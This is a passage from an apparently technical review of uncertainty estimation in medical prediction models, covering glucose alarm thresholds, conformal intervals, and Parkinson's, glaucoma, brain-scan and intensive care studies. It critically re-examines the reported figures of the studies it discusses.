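| Low glucose | Interval | 0.925 | 0.710 | 0.045 |
| High glucose | Point forecast | 0.646 | 0.892 | 0.025 |
| High glucose | Interval | 0.950 | 0.845 | 0.038 |

Recall is the share of events that had an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The result of the missing experiment follows from the algebra, without new data. With thresholds of 90, 101 and 116, point forecasts would have had a recall of 0.925 for low glucose, a precision of 0.710 and a false positive rate of 0.045. The rise in recall from 0.276 therefore shows that 70 is a bad alarm threshold for a point forecast. This is expected because a forecast is a central estimate and seldom goes as low as the reading eventually does, especially two hours ahead.

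The conformal step contributes a way to set all three thresholds from one number, α, but it doesn't guarantee that they are the best thresholds. Lops and colleagues could instead have searched the calibration patients' data for the three thresholds with the highest recall at an acceptable number of alarms. On those patients, the thresholds they found would have performed at least as well as the conformal ones, because the search would have included the conformal ones.

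### How many alarms a day

People who get too many alarms switch them off. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a 2025 review on children and adolescents, describes choosing alarm settings as a choice between risk and nuisance, and recommends thresholds that vary by person and situation. *Glucose alarms approach with flash glucose monitoring system*, another 2025 review, advises first deciding whether a low-glucose alarm should catch missed events or give early warning.

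Lops and colleagues report that raising α cut alarms from more than 90 a day to between 21 and 31, depending on the type of event, with recall still above 0.90. These counts are hard to reconcile with the false positive rate of 0.045. At 15-minute steps there are 96 forecasts a day, so that rate allows at most 4.3 false low-glucose alarms a day. The test set covers about 186 days and contains 48 low-glucose events, or about one every four days. Even if the alarm sounded at all eight steps in the two hours before each event, that would add only about two correct alarms a day, for a total of about six.

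The gap is larger than it first appears because the rate of 0.045 is for α = 0.1, while the 21 to 31 alarms are for values closer to 0.2. A smaller α means wider intervals, so there should be more alarms at α = 0.1. When patients are grouped by how much their glucose varied, the ranges are 31–67 alarms a day for the steadiest group, 36–61 for the middle group and 27–70 for the most variable. Lops and colleagues do not explain these ranges. Each pair adds up to 97 or 98, so if one end counts low alarms and the other high alarms, there is about one alarm for every forecast. This is plausible given the thresholds, because only two-hour forecasts between 116 and 134 mg/dL trigger neither alarm.

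The researchers may have merged repeated alarms for one measure but not for the other. The published figures are not enough to tell, and the system's value depends on the answer. If an alarm at any of the eight steps before an event counts as a detection, six alarms a day at random times would catch about 40% of events, so a recall of 0.925 would be impressive. With 27 random alarms a day, recall would be 93% without any forecast.

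### What a tuned threshold achieves

In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) tuned alarm thresholds directly for point forecasts. They tested several models on data from four clinical trials with people with type 1 diabetes who use automated insulin pumps. An alarm sounded if any forecast for the next hour fell below a cutoff, and could not sound again for an hour. They set each model's cutoff to give about two false alarms a day in one group of patients, then tested it on another group.

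They also measured how early each alarm came. The table compares the best trained model in each trial with a forecast that repeats the last reading.

| Ages in the trial | Last reading, any warning | Last reading, at least 15 minutes | Best model, at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–71 | 99.4% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| 6–13 | 90.7% | 42.5% | 60.4% |
| 2–5 | 91.6% | 30.0% | 49.5% |
| 6–79 | 98.0% | 66.5% | 85.5% |

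If any warning before the event counts, using the last reading as the forecast catches more than 90% of events, with about two false alarms a day. The forecasting models do better than this only when the warning has to come early enough for the patient to eat something. Lops and colleagues do not report warning times, so their recall of 0.925 could include many alarms that came just before the event. The two studies differ in patients, sensors and rules for counting events, but the comparison suggests that high recall is easy to achieve when warning time is ignored.

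The best alarm threshold can even be lower than the clinical one. Prendin, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a decision support system for post bariatric hypoglycaemia*, forecast the sharp drops in glucose that some people have after weight-loss surgery. They defined hypoglycemia as glucose below 54 mg/dL and tested alarm thresholds from 35 to 80. Higher thresholds caught more events but caused more false alarms. The best model, a simple one that predicts from the last few readings, best balanced precision and recall at a threshold of 42. At that threshold, it caught 84% of events in the test data, with one false alarm every six days and a median warning of 10 minutes. Using the lower end of a prediction interval can only raise the effective threshold, so it could not have produced this result.

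Namazi and Shakeri found that fixed-threshold alarms missed more events soon after an insulin dose. When they required at least 15 minutes' warning, recall averaged over all trained models and trials was 49.5% for events that began within half an hour after a dose and 67.6% for the others. Forecast errors were also larger after a dose. An interval that widened at such times would trigger its alarm at a higher forecast than usual. Namazi and Shakeri tested only point forecasts, so it is unknown whether this would catch more events without too many false alarms.

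### Intervals that vary from case to case

Romano and colleagues call the fixed width of split conformal intervals a major limitation. Their alternative, conformalized quantile regression, starts with a model that predicts two percentiles of the outcome, such as the 5th and the 95th. The range between them can be wide for one case and narrow for another, but nothing guarantees its coverage. The conformal step corrects this with a score for each calibration case:

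score = the larger of (lower percentile − reading) and (reading − upper percentile)

The score is positive if the reading is outside the range and negative if it is inside. The correction is the kth smallest score, with k as in split conformal prediction. The method extends both ends of every range by that amount, so a negative correction narrows the ranges.

Suppose the model predicts a range of 100–120 mg/dL on a quiet night and 75–145 after a meal. A reading of 112 on the quiet night scores −8, and a reading of 157 after the meal scores 12. If the correction from the whole calibration set is 8, the final intervals are 92–128 and 67–153. Both are centered at 110, but only the second extends below 70. An alarm based on these intervals would treat the two cases differently, which no single threshold on the point forecast could do.

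In a simulation by Romano and colleagues with a target of 90%, split conformal intervals and the new intervals both covered about 91% of outcomes, but their average lengths were 2.91 and 1.99, respectively. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2023) examines two other ways to vary the width. Normalized conformal prediction divides each calibration error by the model's σ, then multiplies by the new case's σ. This method could turn the evidential σ of Tan and McBeth's models into intervals with a coverage guarantee. Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates separately within groups, much as Lops and colleagues did for each horizon.

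Conformalized quantile regression still guarantees coverage only on average. Like many forms of recalibration, its correction doesn't change how the intervals rank by width, so it cannot make width track error any better.

Lops and colleagues included this method as a baseline. Its coverage was 0.891, 0.889 and 0.883 at the three horizons, with average widths of 40.2, 70.7 and 103.5 mg/dL. These intervals are mostly wider than the fixed ones, but the underlying model was also less accurate, so this doesn't show that varying the width is a disadvantage. The researchers did not test alarms with these intervals or check whether wider ones had larger errors. Such a test could have shown whether using uncertainty improves alarms beyond what shifting the threshold achieves.

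### Withholding uncertain forecasts

Maqsood and colleagues extended this approach in forecasts of glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead for people with type 1 diabetes, using two datasets of 12 and 24 people. After conformalized quantile regression, they applied conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the share of readings outside the interval. For example, the loss could be 1 when a reading is below 70 and the whole interval lies above it, and 0 otherwise. The method widens all intervals by the same factor until the average loss on the calibration data is low enough. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new case then stays within the limit.

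This works only if widening an interval can never increase the loss. Maqsood and colleagues give a second example that fails this condition. It assigns a loss of 1 whenever the interval extends below 70, which happens more often with wider intervals. They do not specify which loss they used. They acknowledge that overlapping glucose windows are not exchangeable, so they treat coverage as something to verify on new patients. Coverage at the one-hour horizon held up fairly well under stress, falling by about 1 percentage point at night and about 2 points when the researchers removed 30% of the glucose readings from the input.

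The system defers a forecast, marking it for review by the user or a clinician, if the interval reaches below 70 or is wider than a set limit. Coverage and width before and after deferral were as follows:

| Dataset and horizon | Coverage, all forecasts | Deferred | Average width, all (mg/dL) | Average width, not deferred (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM, 30 minutes | 91.0% | 5.1% | 17.9 | 16.5 |
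| OhioT1DM, 60 minutes | 90.5% | 5.6% | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| BrisT1D, 30 minutes | 91.5% | 5.3% | 18.4 | 16.9 |
| BrisT1D, 60 minutes | 90.9% | 5.9% | 19.8 | 17.9 |

These averages imply that the deferred intervals were about 44 to 50 mg/dL wide, nearly three times as wide as the others. Maqsood and colleagues also report that average error at one hour fell when they left out the deferred forecasts, so those forecasts had larger errors on average than the rest. This is some evidence that wider intervals go with larger errors. Lops and colleagues used fixed intervals, which could not provide such evidence.

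The evidence is coarse because it compares only two groups. Maqsood and colleagues do not report the errors of the deferred forecasts or a rank correlation between interval width and error. They also don't separate forecasts deferred for a wide interval from those deferred for a low one, or report how many in each group preceded hypoglycemia, so it is unclear whether the forecasts deferred by the width limit were dangerous or only inaccurate.

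The deferral rate is surprisingly low. The width limit was the 90th percentile of the calibration widths, so about 10% of similar forecasts should exceed it, even before counting those whose intervals reach below 70. Only 5 to 6% of the test forecasts met either condition. Intervals for the test patients may have been narrower than those for the calibration patients, but the paper gives no explanation.

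The reported accuracy of the forecasts behind these intervals also calls for caution. At one hour on OhioT1DM, the root mean squared error was 9.1 mg/dL, compared with 31.1 for Zhu and colleagues' model. Most of the improvement comes from a final correction step; the error was 23.0 without it. Yet the intervals without that step covered 88% of readings with an average width of only 24.5 mg/dL. If errors of that size were normally distributed, intervals would have to be about 72 mg/dL wide to cover as many readings. Rare, very large errors and intervals that widen where errors are large could explain part of the difference, but a threefold gap seems too large for them to explain fully.

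For someone at home, deferring 5 to 6% of forecasts made every five minutes means about 15 to 17 deferrals a day, although many would come in clusters. The system both raises a hypoglycemia alarm and defers when the interval reaches below 70. It therefore leaves the decision to a person whenever it warns of low glucose, and at night nobody may be awake to make it. Maqsood and colleagues acknowledge that deferral requires someone to respond and that the workload still needs testing in practice.

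## Disease progression: Parkinson's disease, glaucoma and brain measurements

A glucose forecast can be checked against a sensor reading within an hour or two. In diseases that progress over months or years, the outcome is a clinician's rating, a rule-based classification or a brain scan, and researchers may have only a few of these per patient. In a study of Parkinson's disease, rescaling brought coverage fairly close to its target, but σ was unrelated to error. In a study of glaucoma, uncertainty identified many of the model's mistakes. The two models learned to estimate uncertainty in different ways, and the outcomes used to test them were themselves uncertain.

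### Parkinson's severity from speech

*Uncertainty-aware personalized estimation of Parkinson’s disease severity from longitudinal speech* (Shahriar, 2026) estimates patients' current motor score on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (UPDRS), a clinician's rating of movement symptoms from 0 to 108. It does not forecast future scores. The data come from 42 people with early, unmedicated Parkinson's disease who recorded themselves holding the vowel "ah" every week for six months. Shahriar trained an LSTM network on 32 of them and tested it on the other 10. The network used 16 voice measures from each of ten successive recordings, and its mean absolute error was 0.56 points.

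The original σ values would have made the intervals much too narrow, so Shahriar multiplied every σ by the same factor, reported as 6.21. The intervals then covered 61.7% of scores at one σ and 87.7% at two σ, against targets of 68% and 95%. The Pearson correlation between σ and absolute error was −0.010 (p = 0.80). Multiplying every σ by the same factor does not change this correlation.

The coverage is still too low, and the missing correlation may be part of the reason. The average σ was 0.139 before scaling, or about 0.86 points after it, which is larger than the root mean squared error of 0.74. If every forecast had a σ of 0.86 and the errors were normal, the intervals would cover about 75% and 98% of scores. If instead half the forecasts had a σ of 0.4 and half a σ of 1.3, with equally large errors in both halves, coverage would be about 67% and 86%, much closer to what Shahriar found.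 Variation in σ that is unrelated to error therefore lowers coverage, because the forecasts with a small σ miss too often.

The coverage figures may also be too high. A correlation of −0.010 across all 1,296 test forecasts would have a p-value of about 0.72. The reported p-value of 0.80 fits about half that many forecasts, so Shahriar may have used one half of the test forecasts to find the factor and the other half to check it. If both halves came from the same ten patients, coverage in new patients could be lower.

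### Why the spread of a hidden state need not follow error

Shahriar's σ consists of the standard deviations of the network's hidden state, and is not a direct estimate of the error in the motor score. The hidden state is a short list of numbers, with no clinical unit, that represents the patient's condition. For each number, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation s. It draws a random value from each of these distributions, and a final layer computes the motor score as the sum of the values, weighted by w. The factor of 6.21 therefore also converts σ into UPDRS points, and does not by itself mean that the model was six times too confident.

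Training rewards the network mainly for a small squared error. Averaged over the random draws, this is

expected squared error = (score − average estimate)² + sum of w²s²

The actual score appears only in the first term, and s appears only in the second. A smaller s lowers the loss by the same amount whether the estimate is excellent or ten points off. Raising s for difficult cases therefore never reduces the loss, whereas it would with the log likelihood described earlier.

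Another part of the loss keeps s from shrinking to zero by pulling each hidden distribution toward a standard normal one. Shahriar gave this part a weight of 0.1. With only these two parts, the best value is

s² = 0.1 / (0.1 + 2w²)

This formula gives every patient the same s (0.14 if w is 1.6, for example). Two other parts of the loss concern the division of patients into mild, moderate and severe stages, and penalize spread mainly near the boundaries between stages. They can make s vary with how close a patient is to a boundary, but not with how wrong the estimate is.

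An experiment with noisy training data fits this account. Shahriar added random noise to the training scores, retrained the model, and tested it on the original scores:

| Standard deviation of added noise (points) | Mean absolute error (points) | Average σ before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.561 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.639 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 1.083 | 0.159 |

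The error nearly doubled, but average σ rose by only 14%. Shahriar interprets the increase as a sign that the model partly reflects the added ambiguity. With the original factor of 6.21, however, σ would have been about 1.0, while the root mean squared error was 1.37. The experiment also compares five separately trained models, so it cannot show whether any one of them gives a larger σ to its worse estimates. Shahriar advises against treating σ as a validated indicator of an individual prediction's reliability.

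### Scores that no clinician gave

The 42 people made recordings every week, but clinicians rated them less often. The dataset's page, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009), describes the motor score as "linearly interpolated". The dataset's creators, Tsanas, Little and Ramig (2021), write in *Remote Assessment of Parkinson’s Disease Symptom Severity* that clinicians rated each person at the start, after three months and after six months. The researchers drew straight lines between these ratings and read off a value for every recording. They justify this with evidence that early, unmedicated Parkinson's disease progresses almost linearly on average, and assume that symptoms did not fluctuate wildly between visits.

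For nearly all recordings, "error" therefore means the distance between the model's estimate and a straight line. If a patient had a bad week and the voice recordings reflected it, a correct estimate would count as an error. The straight lines also remove the week-to-week variation that a good σ should include. Tsanas and colleagues note that two expert raters can differ by 4–5 points on the same patient. A σ that matched the uncertainty in a clinician's score for that week would probably be several points, and it would look far too wide in this test.

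Interpolation also reduces the amount of independent evidence. The ten test patients had about 1,400 recordings but only 30 clinical ratings, and one unusual rating changes the interpolated scores for months of recordings. With 30 independent errors, a measured correlation near zero would be compatible with a true correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36. With ten, the range would be about −0.63 to 0.63. The p-value of 0.80 was calculated as if the forecasts were independent, so the way the network was trained is better evidence against this σ than the measured correlation.

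Straight lines are also easy to predict. Repeating the patient's last score gave a mean absolute error of 0.591, only 0.03 points worse than the model. This may understate how well repetition works. Patients' scores differed from their own averages by 1.6 points on average, which for a straight line means a total change of about 6.5 points. Over 140 recordings, that is about 0.05 points per recording, or perhaps 0.1 if the line changes direction at three months. An error of 0.591 would make more sense if the repeated score were about ten recordings old. Repeating the score from the preceding recording should be much more accurate than the model.

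### Doubts about the accuracy itself

An error of 0.56 points for new patients is hard to accept given other work on the same data. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) estimated the total UPDRS score, which includes more than movement symptoms, and kept all of each person's recordings in either the training or the test data. Their linear model had a mean absolute error of 9.12 points, slightly worse than the 8.91 from always predicting the training average. Its R², the share of variation in the scores that a model explains, was −0.037, and a more flexible model had an R² of −0.483, whereas Shahriar reports 0.989.

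The different target and the simpler models could explain part of this gap. But Shahriar's network reached an R² of 0.92 with a single recording, so its use of ten recordings is not the main reason. The network also learns a set of numbers for each training patient, which new patients lack. Removing this component should barely change the error for new patients, but it raised that error from 0.561 to 0.715.

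A second test by Shahriar adds to the doubt. Shahriar trained the model on the earlier part of each patient's record and used it to estimate scores in the later part. The error was 2.99 points, more than five times the error for patients absent from the training data, although training on a patient's earlier scores should reduce the error. The larger figure is closer to other results. Tsanas and colleagues trained on other patients and on the first month of a person's data, using speech degraded to imitate a mobile phone call. Their error for the total score over the next five months was 3.7 points for men and 4.9 for women.

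One possible explanation is that information about the test patients reached the model despite the split by patient, but the published results neither confirm this nor rule it out. Comparing σ with error would be more useful on the later-record test, where the errors are large enough to matter to a clinician.

### Glaucoma: uncertainty about a yes-or-no forecast

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and gradually narrows the field of vision. Moradi, Cao-Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse-Observation Multi-Horizon Glaucoma Progression Forecasting with Biologically Constrained Temporal Consistency*, forecast whether an eye will have worsened after two, three and four years. Their model uses a scan of the nerve fiber layer around the optic nerve, a map of the visual field, and basic patient data such as age from each of two visits about a year apart. Because the damage is irreversible, training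 penalizes any forecast in which the risk falls from one year to the next. The dataset contains 13,087 overlapping sequences of visits from 5,645 eyes of 3,593 patients. The researchers tested the model by five-fold cross-validation, with all of a patient's sequences in the same fold.

Forecasts here are scored as right or wrong, not by how far off they are. For this scoring, an eye counts as having progressed if at least two of three established rules for detecting worsening in visual-field tests indicate progression.

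Uncertainty is the Tsallis entropy of the predicted probability, a variant of ordinary entropy that reacts more strongly to small probabilities. It depends only on how close the probability is to 0.5, so it adds no information beyond the probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, it still rises with the error rate. A forecast of 0.45 that the researchers count as "no progression" will then be wrong 45% of the time, and a forecast of 0.02 only 2% of the time. Training compares these probabilities with the outcomes, whereas Shahriar's training never compared s with the error.

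The correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.369. Accuracy was 0.132 lower in the most uncertain quarter of forecasts than in the least uncertain quarter. Moradi and colleagues also report the error rate after setting aside the most uncertain forecasts:

| Forecasts kept | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5.3% |

These rates imply that about 30% of the forecasts in the most uncertain tenth were wrong. Sending that tenth to a specialist would catch nearly 60% of all mistakes, but the forecasts for about 70% of the eyes referred would have been correct.

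The correlation of 0.369 is better than a comparison with the 0.68 for glucose forecasts suggests. Only 5.3% of the forecasts here are wrong, and when mistakes are this rare, even a good measure of uncertainty has a modest correlation, as with the glucose risk zones. The number of mistakes also limits the difference in accuracy between quarters, which could not exceed 0.21 here even if every mistake were in the most uncertain quarter. This difference is a poor basis for ranking models, because a small one can mean either that the model makes few mistakes or that its uncertainty does not separate them well. Moradi and colleagues nevertheless present their 0.132 as the best result because it is the smallest among five models.

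The model's uncertainty was much less useful on 108 eyes that the researchers held out to compare the model with three specialists. Removing the most uncertain 20% of forecasts left an error rate of 16% to 22%, depending on which specialist's set of eyes they used. To keep errors below 5.5%, the model could have classified only 5% to 31% of the eyes by itself, whereas in cross-validation it met that limit without setting any forecasts aside. The held-out figures are also inconsistent. The model's overall accuracy on these eyes was 90%, so removing 20% of forecasts could leave an error rate of at most 12.5% (10 errors in 80 forecasts). All the data came from one center, so the model also needs testing at other hospitals.

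The outcome labels in this study are also uncertain. Pairs of specialists agreed on 77% to 90% of the eyes they both judged. The three rules use the same visual-field measurements, so a patient's tiredness on the day of a test can make all three wrong, and a vote among them would not correct this. Some confident forecasts may therefore be correct but counted as mistakes because the label is wrong.

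Noise of this kind makes uncertainty look less informative than it is. Suppose half of a model's numerical forecasts have a correct σ of 2 and half have a correct σ of 6. If the errors are normally distributed and the outcomes are measured exactly, the Pearson correlation between σ and absolute error is 0.51. If measuring the outcome adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 4, the correlation falls to 0.29 for the same model. Researchers can estimate this effect only if they know how noisy the outcome is, for example from repeated ratings of the same patients.

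### Bands around a whole brain trajectory

Brain scans give a measured value at each visit, so outcomes don't have to be interpolated, but patients come in irregularly. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal prediction to these measurements. Its models use only information from a person's first visit to forecast the volumes of the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, which grow. The data come from 2,200 people in two long-running US studies.

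Coverage applies to the person's whole trajectory, so a band succeeds only if it contains every later measurement. This is stricter than covering each measurement separately. If a person has five later visits and each interval has an independent 90% chance of containing the measurement, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

To reach 90% for whole trajectories, the researchers give each person in the calibration set a single score:

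score = largest value of |measurement − forecast| / σ over all of the person's visits

A person whose errors are 0.5, 1.2 and 2.1 times their σ has a score of 2.1, the largest of the three. With 414 people in the calibration set, R is the 374th smallest score, and every new person gets a band of ±Rσ around the forecast at each time. The method does not need visits at fixed times, because σ is available for any date.

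Tassopoulou and colleagues tested five kinds of model. Without the conformal step, two had bands that were too wide and three, including dropout sampling and bootstrapping, had bands that were too narrow. With it, all five reached the 90% target on average over ten random splits of the data.

The bands also widened with time since the first visit, but the researchers do not report whether forecasts with wider bands had larger errors at the same point in time. The conformal step multiplies every σ by the same R, so it could not have improved the ranking of forecasts by uncertainty.

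Results for subgroups suggest that σ did not increase as much as error did. With a single R for everyone, the hippocampus bands covered too few trajectories among people with mild cognitive impairment, people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and Asian participants. A separate R for each group restored 90% coverage, but small groups have little data for estimating it. Only 87 participants were Asian, which leaves about 16 for calibration, and for 90% coverage R is then the largest of their scores.

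Two related studies also report intervals that widen with the forecast horizon. Diaz-Rincon (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs*, reached the intended average coverage with shorter intervals than traditional methods. Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, found close to 90% coverage for five-year forecasts. They also found that epistemic uncertainty was higher for rare patterns of progression, and that it rose together with error when they applied the model to patients from a different study.

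Tassopoulou and colleagues also tried using the lower end of the band to find people whose mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's disease. The usual risk score is the predicted change in hippocampus volume per month. They instead calculated this change from the lower end of the band, which is the worst plausible case. For the dropout model with conformal bands, this raised the share of progressors found from 74.0% to 91.5%.

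Most of this gain came from flagging more people. The reported figures imply that the share flagged rose from about 61% to 83% of the 720 patients. Flagging 83% at random would find 83% of progressors. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a score ranks progressors above stable patients regardless of the threshold, fell from 0.608 to 0.526, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It fell for all ten model versions the researchers tested.

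The likely reason is that the formula divides the distance to the band's edge by the time between visits, and the band is already fairly wide after a short time. If the lower edge is 0.2 units below the forecast after six months, it adds 0.033 units of apparent decline per month. If it is 0.6 units below after five years, it adds only 0.01. The high-risk threshold was a decline of 0.02 per month, so a patient with no predicted decline could be flagged as high risk because the next visit was soon.

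## Intensive care models that pass uncertain patients to clinicians

In the glaucoma study, setting aside the most uncertain tenth of forecasts caught more than half of the mistakes. The same rule appears to backfire for many conditions in intensive care. It passes patients to clinicians when their predicted probability has high entropy, and for a rare condition those are mostly the patients at highest risk. The remaining patients are harder to rank by risk, although fewer of them are ill.

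### Twenty-five conditions from records and X-rays

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested this kind of deferral on models that predict which of 25 conditions a patient has during an intensive care stay. The data come from one Boston hospital and pair each patient's record of measurements over time with a chest X-ray. The training set has 7,841 pairs. The main model, MedFuse, uses one network for the measurements and another for the image, then combines their outputs into a separate probability for each condition.

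The main measure is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half.

For selective AUROC, the researchers remove the patients with the highest entropy, calculate AUROC for those who remain, and average the results over many deferral rates. If the removed patients were the ones the model ranked worst, selective AUROC would be higher than ordinary AUROC. On average over the 25 conditions, it was lower for every model:

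| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.42 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.41 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| DrFuse, another combined model | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.54 |
| MeTra, another combined model | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.32 |

Lechuga López and colleagues write that combining the two data sources substantially degrades selective prediction. Their averages don't support this. MedFuse has the highest selective AUROC of the five models, and it lost less from deferral than the model that used records alone.

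The results for single conditions are more informative. The table shows MedFuse's results for eight conditions, ordered by how common each was in the training data.

| Condition | Share of patients | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential hypertension | 44.1% | 0.676 | 0.714 |
| Cardiac dysrhythmias | 37.4% | 0.694 | 0.727 |
| Respiratory failure | 28.4% | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| Septicemia | 22.2% | 0.776 | 0.752 |
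| Shock | 18.0% | 0.820 | 0.748 |
| Diabetes with complications | 11.8% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Conduction disorders | 10.8% | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly stroke) | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 |

Selective AUROC was higher than ordinary AUROC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients, and lower for 15 of the 16 rarer ones. The reported spread of the selective values averages about ±0.14, so a small difference for one condition could be noise, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be due to chance. MedFuse's ordinary AUROC was higher for stroke than for almost any other condition, but after deferral it was only slightly above 0.5, the value expected from random ranking.

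### Why deferral removes the patients at highest risk

Entropy is highest at a predicted risk of 0.5. When every predicted risk is below 0.5, as is common for a rare condition, entropy rises with predicted risk, so the patients with the most uncertain predictions are also those predicted most likely to be ill.

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups, and its predictions are perfectly calibrated:

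| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients with the condition | Entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 8% | 200 | 16 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 0.97 |

The condition affects 70 patients, or 7%. Deferral starts with the group at 40%, which contains more than half of them, and continues with the group at 8%:

| Deferred | AUROC of the rest | Ill patients among the rest | Share of the rest who are ill |
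|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 70 | 7.0% |
| 10% | 0.66 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 14 | 2.0% |

AUROC falls because the ill patients who were easiest to recognize are no longer in the group. The 14 ill patients in the last row look exactly like the 686 healthy ones, so the model cannot rank them higher. Missing these patients is the most dangerous kind of mistake, because the model gave them a low risk with low uncertainty and no clinician will review them.

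For a common condition, deferral raises AUROC instead of lowering it. Suppose 300 patients have a risk of 10%, 400 have a risk of 50%, and 300 have a risk of 90%. Deferring the 400 in the middle leaves two groups that are easy to tell apart, so AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.90.

This could also explain why conduction disorders were the one rare condition for which selective AUROC did not fall. The model that used X-rays alone had an AUROC of 0.814 for these disorders, compared with 0.627 for the model that used records alone. Many of these patients have pacemakers, which are easy to see on an X-ray. MedFuse could therefore have given many of them a risk close to 1, where entropy is low, so they would not have been passed to clinicians.

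A fall in selective AUROC does not mean that deferral harms patients. In the example, every prediction is "no condition" because every risk is below 0.5, so the share of wrong predictions is the share of ill patients, which falls from 7% to 2%. Entropy therefore performs well on the selective prediction curves described earlier, which plot failures among accepted cases. Deferring 100 patients by entropy leaves 30 ill patients without review, compared with about 63 if the 100 were chosen at random.

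Selective AUROC would be the right measure if the hospital used the model to rank the remaining patients, for example to decide whom to test first. If the remaining patients receive routine care, the number of ill patients among them matters more. Lechuga López and colleagues do not report that number.

They do report the area under the precision-recall curve, but its value also depends on how common the condition is. A random ranking's score roughly equals the share of patients who are ill, so the score tends to fall when deferral removes mostly ill patients. For stroke, it fell from 0.432 to 0.075.

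### Calibration error within a class

Lechuga López and colleagues blame miscalibration. Their overall calibration error is the expected calibration error described earlier, in the version that compares the model's confidence in the more likely outcome with the share of correct predictions. They also calculate it separately for patients with the condition (the positive class) and patients without it (the negative class):

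error within a class = sum over confidence bins of (patients of the class in the bin / all patients of the class) × |accuracy − average confidence|

MedFuse's error, averaged over the 25 conditions, was 2.08 percentage points overall, but 49.20 within the positive class and 8.86 within the negative class. For acute myocardial infarction (heart attack), the corresponding errors were 0.76, 86.93 and 8.05. The researchers conclude that a low overall error hides severe miscalibration, especially for rare conditions.

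The perfectly calibrated model in the example would look just as bad. It predicts "no condition" for all 70 ill patients, with an average confidence of 75%. None of these predictions is correct, so the error within the positive class is 75 points. For the 930 healthy patients, all predictions are correct and the average confidence is 94.4%, so the error is 5.6 points. The model is overconfident for the ill patients and underconfident for the healthy ones, and the two errors cancel exactly:

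70 × 75 ≈ 930 × 5.6

The heart attack figures follow the same pattern. Patients with a heart attack made up 8.57% of the training data, and multiplying their error of 86.93 points by that share gives 7.4 points. Multiplying the other patients' error of 8.05 points by their 91.43% share also gives 7.4. One would therefore expect a large error within the positive class from a calibrated model that cannot separate ill patients from healthy ones very well. As with the atrial fibrillation models of Bench and colleagues, the groups depend on the outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction.

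The error within the positive class is real, since a patient who is having a heart attack will, on average, receive a confident prediction of "no heart attack." Recalibration cannot fix this without making the probabilities wrong for everyone else. The model would need better information, such as a blood test it doesn't already use.

Across conditions and training runs, a larger calibration error within the positive class was associated with a lower selective AUROC, which Lechuga López and colleagues present as a sign that calibration drives selective performance. The rarity of a condition explains both. When a condition is rare, most ill patients receive a low predicted risk, which raises the error within the positive class, and deferral removes the few with a higher predicted risk, which lowers selective AUROC. The comparison between models also counts against calibration as the main cause.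 The X-ray model had by far the largest overall calibration error, at 9.41 points, but its AUROC fell by only 0.011 after deferral, compared with 0.056 for the records model, which had the smallest error. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not establish a causal mechanism, and name the imbalance between ill and healthy patients as a likely major driver.

### Temperature scaling and upweighting

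Temperature scaling is a simple form of recalibration. It converts each predicted risk p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides all the log-odds by one number T, and converts them back. Developers choose T on held-out data. With T = 2, a risk of 2% becomes 12.5% and a risk of 20% becomes 33%, so predictions become less extreme.

For MedFuse, this reduced the overall calibration error from 2.08 to 1.97 points and left selective AUROC at 0.705. Selective AUROC could hardly have changed, because the hospital would defer the same patients as before. Entropy depends only on how far the log-odds are from zero, so dividing them all by the same positive number keeps patients in the same order.

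Upweighting changes more. During training, it makes each error on a patient with a rare condition count more than an error on a patient without it. Lechuga López and colleagues found the following averages for MedFuse:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Upweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| Selective AUROC | 0.705 | 0.764 |
| Calibration error, overall | 2.08 | 4.88 |
| Calibration error, positive class | 49.20 | 8.36 |
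| Calibration error, negative class | 8.86 | 6.45 |

Selective AUROC rose for all 16 conditions that affected less than 23% of patients, including stroke, where it went from 0.560 to 0.872. It fell for eight of the nine more common conditions, including respiratory failure, where it went from 0.872 to 0.826. The average selective AUROC of DrFuse and MeTra also rose after upweighting, but only to about the level of their ordinary AUROC.

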